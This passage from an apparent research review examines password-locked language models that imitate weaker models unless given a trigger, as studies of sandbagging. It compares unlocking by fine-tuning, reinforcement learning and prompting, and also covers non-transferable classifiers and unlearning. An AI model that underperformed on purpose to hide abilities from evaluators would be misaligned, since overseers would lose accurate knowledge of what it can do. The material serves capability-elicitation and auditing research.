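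Here $x$ is a problem, pwd is the password, and $\pi^{weak}(x)$ and $\pi^{strong}(x)$ are answers from a weak model and a strong one. The first set teaches the model to answer badly by default, and the second teaches it to answer well when the password appears before and after the problem. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would not unlock for just any odd sentence.

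The weak answers are real attempts. They come from a smaller model that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained to imitate the strong one, so the locked model looks less able rather than uncooperative. The four main tasks were these:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
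| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

To unlock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on problems with good answers, leaving the password out of the prompts. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They used the locked model's accuracy with the password as the ceiling.

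### One demonstration can be enough

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Performance on code and maths came close to the ceiling. Performance on explaining mistakes fell well short of it, probably because of the demonstrations. The strong model had learned that task partly by reinforcement learning and had become better than the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the gap nearly closed.

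Restoring performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from a full written answer than from a multiple-choice one, and that the written answer is harder to memorise. The right letter out of four carries at most 2 bits of information, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and the model learns from each of them. An image label is much closer to an MMLU answer, since one class out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits. This may partly explain why attackers on image classifiers usually needed hundreds of labelled pictures or more, although 50 pictures of digits were enough to unlock SpanKey.

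"One demonstration" understates what the attacker needs. With a single example, Greenblatt and colleagues trained for 256, 512 or 1,024 epochs and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the test problems. An attacker who chooses the same way needs more problems whose answers can be checked, though checking is usually less work than writing solutions.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team had to find the locked ones without knowing how the first team had locked them. Both locked models imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the password was missing.

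| | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Where it underperforms | On many kinds of task | Only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises |
| Password | A string of unused special tokens at the start of the prompt | Two-space rather than four-space indentation in the list of tools |
| After one demonstration of the same task | More accurate than with the password | Up about 35 points, against 13 with the password |
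| After one demonstration of another task | Large gains on most other tasks | Almost no gain elsewhere |

The team looking for locked models trained for many epochs on one transcript of a stronger model solving the task, and again kept the best epoch. Taylor and colleagues obtained Oak's figure after the game, because the team had run out of time to train on hacking exercises.

Both models ended up performing better than they did with the password alone. Oak's recovered fraction, measured against its accuracy with the password, is about 270%, so removing the lock can't account for most of its gain. Fine-tuning on one example also raised an unlocked model's score on hard science questions by 10 points. At tic-tac-toe, it raised most models to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

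### Unlocking one task can unlock others

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained on 512 demonstrations from one kind of problem and tested the model on other kinds. They divided the maths problems by topic and by difficulty, and the MMLU questions into four groups of subjects. They locked another model on both code and maths, then unlocked it with demonstrations of only one. Accuracy on the other problems was usually as high as when the demonstrations covered every kind, though it varied between the MMLU groups.

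This also happened when each kind of problem had its own password, and even with few demonstrations. However, these models were locked less effectively. They were more accurate without the password and less accurate with it than models with a single password, so there was less accuracy to recover.

The attacks on image classifiers that used labelled blocked pictures couldn't show this kind of spread, because they trained and tested on the same classes. Algebra demonstrations contain no geometry, so the spread is important evidence on whether fine-tuning restores an ability or teaches it again.

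Locking can also extend to problems outside the locking data. When Greenblatt and colleagues left out one category of problems, the model underperformed on that category too, and unlocking it took about as many demonstrations as usual.

Unlocking a model on one task can also unlock it on others, but Oak is an exception. Training Cedar on one science question raised its accuracy by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its accuracy on that task by 7 points but did not improve its accuracy on the hacking exercises.

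The difference probably depends on whether the demonstrations contradict the model's locked behavior. Cedar imitates the weaker model on nearly every task unless the password is present, so a good answer to almost any problem contradicts that behavior. Oak's lock applies only to a particular kind of hacking task. Demonstrations of ordinary reasoning largely match what Oak already does, so training on them should do little to change the lock. An attacker who trains Oak this way is in the same position as one who fine-tunes an NTL classifier on permitted pictures.

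The passwords that Greenblatt and colleagues assigned to each subject are consistent with this explanation, because their models were locked on every subject and so every demonstration worked against some part of the lock. A narrow lock on a task that the attacker doesn't think to train on may therefore be much safer than a broad one.

### When nobody can supply good demonstrations

The demonstrations in the main tests mostly came from GPT-4 or from answer keys. A thief with unlimited access to GPT-4's answers has little need for a stolen model with seven billion weights, although a human expert could write one or two demonstrations instead. The worrying case for an evaluator is a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to demonstrate it.

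Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model than the ones they had locked. The unlocked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, even with more demonstrations. Training on the weak model's own answers raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks. Fine-tuning seems able to partly unlock a model even when the examples are bad.

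An attacker who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. For code, running a program against test cases is enough. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their simplest method, expert iteration, works as follows:

1. The locked model writes one answer to each of 640 problems.
2. A checker marks the answers, and the attacker keeps the best 64, choosing at random between equals.
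3. The attacker fine-tunes the model on those 64 answers.
4. The improved model writes the next 640 answers, and the cycle runs 50 times.

If the locked model solves 10% of the problems, the first round yields 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If it solves 1%, the set contains about six correct answers and 58 wrong ones. If it solves none, the method has no correct answers to train on.

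The results fit this arithmetic. Expert iteration recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes, as did repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Recovery was worse on maths, because the model that imitated Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution. When the locked model imitated random tokens instead, reinforcement learning mostly failed to find good answers to reinforce. Training first on a few medium-quality demonstrations often gave high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

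A full run of expert iteration requires 32,000 checked answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues report that each reinforcement-learning run takes about three hours on one graphics card. These requirements are modest when software can check the answers. The approach helps little with image classification, where checking an answer usually requires knowing the label.

### Harder locks and newer tests

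One objection to all these results is that the researchers added the lock by fine-tuning an already capable model, and later fine-tuning easily undoes such changes. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a small model with 18 million weights applied simple functions to a row of four digits. They locked some models from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough.

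*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tried to strengthen password locks before testing them by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal signals on chosen inputs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) attacked two of those circuit-broken models and two with ordinary password locks. All four are versions of Mistral, either a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or an instruct model, which has also learned to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password, with the standard deviation over five trials for the training attacks.

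| Attack | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise on the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
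| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

The last row is their own method. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier tokens. The method looks for heads whose outputs stop varying together with those of related heads when the model underperforms, and it needs no password to find them. It then replaces the output $z$ of each selected head with

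$$z' = g\,z + u\,(v^{\top}z)$$

and trains only $g$, $u$ and $v$ on correct examples. Since $g$ and $u$ start at zero, the selected heads begin switched off.

These results look very different from the earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered little from the password-locked models, while five solved examples in the prompt, which require no training, took both above 50%. Greenblatt and colleagues had guarded against this on MMLU by including a correct example in the prompts they used for locking. Prompting was also unreliable in Taylor and colleagues' game, where the best-hidden model, Cedar, gained less from special prompts than some unlocked models did. Whether a prompt can unlock a model therefore seems to depend on how the owner trained the model.

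Several things could explain why fine-tuning did so badly. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from 400 MMLU questions. Their comparisons on other models include budgets of only four and 16 demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for this kind of question. If the locks cover subjects outside MMLU, the attack also had to spread from one task to another, which it failed to do in Oak. Results also varied widely between trials, so an attacker who kept the best run would do better than these averages.

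Circuit breaking did not make the base model harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning all its weights raised accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 28.2% under the ordinary lock. The circuit-broken instruct model was the most resistant, and no attack in the table took it above 40%. If the questions have four options, as in the paper's main benchmarks, guessing would score 25%. Niyigaba and colleagues don't list the accuracy with the password beside these figures, so it is hard to tell how much ability was left to recover.

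Taylor and colleagues also found that training their models to stop refusing harmful requests restored none of their lost performance, although earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found that such training could unlock models. They point out that the earlier training data was often much closer to the test questions. Adding random noise to the weights helped only a little and also raised the scores of models that had never been locked.

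So far, no lock seems to have withstood a test against an attacker who has many good demonstrations of the exact locked task and can tune every setting. But most of these locks were not designed to resist that attacker. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to withhold an ability by researchers who know in advance which methods evaluators will use, including fine-tuning on unrelated examples and on a weaker model's answers.

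### Text classifiers that work on one genre

Non-transferable learning was applied to text before password-locked models appeared. In *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, Zeng and Lu (2022) used BERT, a small language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset, MultiNLI, contains five genres, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. They permitted one genre at a time and blocked another.

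Their method, UNTL, needs no labels for the blocked genre, because it changes only the model's internal features:

$$L_{UNTL} = L_{CE} + \beta L_{DC} - \lambda \min(c,\, d)$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the permitted genre. $L_{DC}$ is the loss of a second classifier that learns to distinguish the genres by their features, and $d$ is the feature distance used in the NTL objective (MMD), capped at $c$. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ balance the terms.

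A normally trained model averaged about 75% accuracy on genres it had not seen. UNTL cut this to between 32.6% and 40.0% and lowered accuracy on permitted data by about one point on average. Guessing gives 33.3%. Like blocked image classifiers, the UNTL model tends to give every input in the blocked genre the same label.

Zeng and Lu also built versions with a key, so that one model could serve both ordinary users and paying members:

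| Key | Blocked genre without the key | Blocked genre with the key | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret sentence before the input | 36.0 | 69.7 | 86% |
| A small added network (adapter) at the input | 36.1 | 74.4 | 98% |

Nobody seems to have published an attack on these classifiers. Zeng and Lu report none in their main experiments. The survey by Hong and colleagues lists UNTL as the only text method, with no test of fine-tuning on either domain.

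The adapter is an obvious target because it has only about 99,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the model, yet restores nearly all of the model's performance. A thief with some labelled sentences from the blocked genre could freeze the stolen model and train a new adapter, much as an attacker forges a passport for an image network. The new adapter might work less well than the owner's, because the owner trained the model and the adapter together. A thief could also disguise the input, as JailNTL does with pictures, by having a modern language model rewrite a telephone conversation in the style of a government document. But a model that can do that can probably also judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the thief would have little reason to steal the classifier.

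## Is the performance restored, or learned again?

When an attack raises a blocked model's accuracy on STL-10 from 10% to 60%, the network may have kept what it needs to recognise STL-10 images, and the attack made it usable again. Or the network may have learned to recognise them again from the attacker's data. The accuracy is the same either way, and the recovered fraction counts every gained point as restored.

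Whether the ability survived the block or was learned again affects what the owner can promise. If it survived, the attacker obtained it with the weights, and a better block might have removed it. If the model learned it from the attacker's data, a better block would not have helped, because the attacker could train another network on the same data. In that case, the owner can promise only that the stolen model is no easier to train than another network.

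Researchers who audit language models also have to distinguish restored abilities from relearned ones. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it answers well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself, so asking a model to act as a professional translator counts, but pasting in a French-English dictionary does not. The researchers point out that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is often unclear whether the fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or teaches it again. Password-locked models avoid this doubt because entering the password shows that the ability is there, but a non-transferable image classifier has no password to try.

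### What each attacker could have learned

JailNTL, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence of restoration. It never changes the classifier's weights, so the classifier can't have learned anything. The disguising network does train, but without labels showing which pictures are cats. Like a reasonable prompt, it changes the form of the input without supplying the answer. But the attack relies on an ability to classify pictures that look permitted, which the owner kept on purpose. JailNTL doesn't show that the classifier can still extract a class from an STL-10 picture in its original form.

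TransNTL uses no images from the blocked domain, so the model can't have learned that domain from examples. It could still have relearned the task from the permitted sample and generalised to the blocked domain in the normal way.

Attacks that use unlabelled blocked pictures have to get the class names from the model, but this may take very little information. Suppose training sorts the pictures by appearance alone into ten groups, one for each class. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten class names to the groups, so choosing the right one takes about 22 bits. Nine labelled pictures, each from a different group, would also be enough to match them. PLUE's 63.8% on the CUTI-domain model therefore shows that the model contributed something, but it may have contributed only which name goes with which group.

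An attack that trains on labelled blocked pictures can teach the model something new from the first step. SOPHON's 72.9% in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues must include some new learning, because it is above the supervised reference. Results below the reference may include some too.

The number of examples needed is more informative. If a stolen model needs far fewer than a fresh network to reach the same accuracy, the rest of the information came from its weights. The SpanKey model that Yan unlocked with 50 labelled digits easily meets this criterion. So do password-locked language models, where unlocking one subject can even unlock subjects with other passwords.

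However, a head start doesn't always mean that the network already had the ability. In the SOPHON experiments, fine-tuning an unprotected network that had learned only the ten ImageNette classes beat training from scratch on CIFAR-10 by about 22 points. The advantage came from the network's general skill with images, which made the new task quick to learn.

Attacks that don't train the weights are easier to interpret. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing the internal signals of eleven password-locked language models recovered the hidden ability about as well as fine-tuning did, while a random change recovered about 0%. Failed attacks are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can recover little from a model that still has the ability, as happened with two models that Niyigaba and colleagues attacked.

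### The missing control

The main objection to calling TransNTL's gains a restoration is that the two domains share their classes. A network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 cats therefore learns something about STL-10 cats, which is why a normal network generalises from one set to the other.

An attacker with 800 CIFAR-10 pictures could train a new network from scratch instead of attacking the protected model. If that network reached 50% accuracy on STL-10, TransNTL's 49.7% on the NTL model would give the attacker no advantage, and its 62.3% on the CUTI-domain model would be a gain of about 12 points.

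A fresh network trained on the same 10% or 1% of the permitted data and tested on the blocked domain would settle whether performance is restored or learned again. This control should start from public ImageNet weights and train on the same noisy and blurred copies as TransNTL. The published results for TransNTL, JailNTL and the 2025 benchmark don't seem to include it, though it would take little more computing than the attack itself.

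The closest substitute is a test in the 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues that used 1% of the permitted data, or 80 pictures. TransNTL raised accuracy on STL-10, the blocked domain, to 57.2% for the CUTI-domain model and 33.1% for the NTL model. RTAL, with the same 80 pictures, lowered the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the permitted domain, from 84.3% to 38.8%. So 80 pictures were too few to rebuild even the permitted task in that network, and they are unlikely to have taught it the blocked task from scratch. This is only a hint, because RTAL may have had poor settings, and the NTL model kept 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the same attack.

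Even the proper control would leave some doubt. The protected model learned from 8,000 permitted pictures and the fresh network from 80 or 800, so any lead the protected model had would include skill on the permitted domain, which the owner never tried to remove. Such a lead would show that stealing the model helps, but not that the blocked ability survived the protection.

### What research on unlearning does better

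Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. The natural reference is a network retrained without that data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the resulting test for language models. Fine-tuning the retrained model on harmless data that includes none of the forgotten content should not bring that content back. If the same fine-tuning brings it back in the unlearned model, that model had kept it.

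Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made the classifiers forget particular training pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. They then fine-tuned only on the remaining training data, much as FTAL does with permitted pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. A network that had never seen those pictures stayed at 50%. Ordinary generalisation therefore can't explain the rise, so the weights must still have held information about the forgotten pictures.

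Results are similar for language models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports an attack that recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested. This figure is for knowledge from the model's initial training, in cases where unlearning had left other abilities largely intact.

Such a reference is harder to find for a non-transferable model. A network that never saw the blocked domain is the normal network, which already scores 68.5% on STL-10. Leaving data out of training doesn't produce a network that recognises cats in CIFAR-10 but not in STL-10, so the owner has to train it to fail on STL-10. The block then probably can't delete the blocked ability without also damaging the permitted one, and can only cut the connection between them. An attack that reconnects them partly restores the performance and partly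 teaches it again, and the distinction matters less here.

The distinction between restored and relearned performance is clearer when the blocked task has different classes from the permitted one, as when Deng and colleagues permitted ImageNette and blocked CIFAR-10. A network trained only on ImageNette can't classify images into CIFAR-10's classes, so it can serve as the reference.

### A thin layer over an old ability

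Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a network offer more direct evidence. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew. They built some with Tracr, a library that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

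In one task, Jain and colleagues took a model that counts one letter in a string, say *a*, and fine-tuned it to count another, *b*, on strings where the two counts always differed by a fixed amount. If there are always three more *b*s than *a*s, the model can get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding 3. On a string with four *a*s and five *b*s, this shortcut gives 7 instead of 5. They call a small added step like this a wrapper, and they found that fine-tuning usually added one and left the old ability in place.

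They tested this in three ways:

- They deleted a few weights or neurons, and the model went back to its original task. Deleting weights adds no examples of the old task, though Jain and colleagues still had to find the right ones.
- They trained a linear probe, a single layer that tries to read an answer from a network's internal signals. It could still retrieve the original model's output.
- They fine-tuned the model on some of its original training data, and the old ability returned within a few steps.

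They found supporting results in language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories.

The wrapper account fits password-locked language models well, since researchers usually locked them by fine-tuning a capable model. It also fits SpanKey, where retraining the last layer was enough to restore performance. It fits NTL less well, because Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning with small learning rates on a model that already had the ability. An NTL owner starts from ImageNet weights, trains the permitted task and the block together, and pushes the internal features of permitted and blocked data apart, so there may be no finished ability for a wrapper to cover.

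### What a probe can find

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) probed image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class when the network had to forget one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The last column replaces the probe with a cruder test that assigns each picture to the class whose average features are nearest.

| Network | Its own answers | Linear probe | Nearest class average |
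|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Random-label (learns random labels for the class) | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn (the same, on the most relevant weights only) | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| SCRUB (learns to disagree with the original network) | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ (raises the loss on the class) | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| SVD (removes directions in the features) | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

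The Random-label network never answers correctly for the forgotten class, but a probe on its features is right 92.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods mainly break the match between the features and the last layer.

The second row is the control, a network trained without the class. A probe on it still reaches 77.4% accuracy, presumably because features learned from the other nine classes also help to distinguish the tenth. Only about 15 of the Random-label network's 92.5 points are therefore evidence of retained knowledge. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD score below the control, so the probe gives no evidence that those networks retained any. On CIFAR-100, the network retrained without one class reached 85.2% under the probe, above the original network's 75.0%, so even a high probe score doesn't show that a network retains knowledge of the class.

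NegGrad+ is the method most similar to NTL. It keeps the ordinary loss low on the retained classes and raises it on the forgotten class, which is the NTL formula with a class in place of a domain. It seems to have damaged the features more than random labels did.

The 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues includes the initFC-FC attack with labelled blocked pictures, which is in effect a linear probe of blocked models. None of the five models scored above 16.8%, whereas Gao and colleagues' unlearned networks scored at least 61.8%. This suggests that blocking scrambles the final features much more thoroughly than unlearning.

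A network that scores near chance may still hold the information, because the training may have failed or the information may survive in an earlier layer. Jain and colleagues say a model has an ability if a linear readout can find the answer at any layer, but initFC-FC tests only the end of the network.

Nobody seems to have published a probe of every layer of a non-transferable classifier. Such a study would need the ImageNet starting weights and a normally trained network as controls. If a probe could identify the classes of STL-10 pictures as well from the middle layers of the blocked network as from those of the normal one, but could not identify them from the final layers, the block would be hiding features that survived. If no layer did better than the ImageNet weights, any gain from an attack would have to come from general image features, the network's remaining skill on the permitted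 domain, or the attacker's data.

### What feature plots and attention maps can show

Papers on these attacks often support their claims with t-SNE plots. t-SNE reduces each picture's features, often hundreds of numbers, to a dot on a plane, and is designed to keep pictures with similar features close together. In the 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues, the STL-10 dots of a normal network overlap the CIFAR-10 dots and partly separate by class. In the blocked models, the STL-10 dots lie apart from the CIFAR-10 dots and their classes are mixed. After TransNTL, the two sets overlap again and the STL-10 dots show some class structure.

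These plots show that the attack changed how the network represents blocked pictures, not only its final answers. They can't show whether the network recovered its old class structure or learned a new one, because the plot would look much the same in both cases. The mixed dots don't prove that the class information was missing before the attack, since reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can hide a direction that a probe would find. The gap between two groups in the plot is also a poor measure of how far apart their features are.

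Gao and colleagues' plot has a similar limit. They show the forgotten class as a distinct group in the Random-label network, next to a plot of the original network, but they don't plot the network retrained without the class. That network might also show a distinct group, given its 77.4% under the probe.

Attention maps for image classifiers, such as those made with Grad-CAM, highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the score for a chosen class. Hong and colleagues planned to release such maps with the benchmark. A map could show whether a blocked model responds to the cat in a photograph or to the background. But a network can respond to the cat without being able to classify it correctly, and a map that shifts onto the cat after an attack is as consistent with new learning as with restoration. If a model gives every blocked picture the same label, a map for the predicted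 class shows only what contributed to that label. A map for the correct class, made before the attack, would be more informative.
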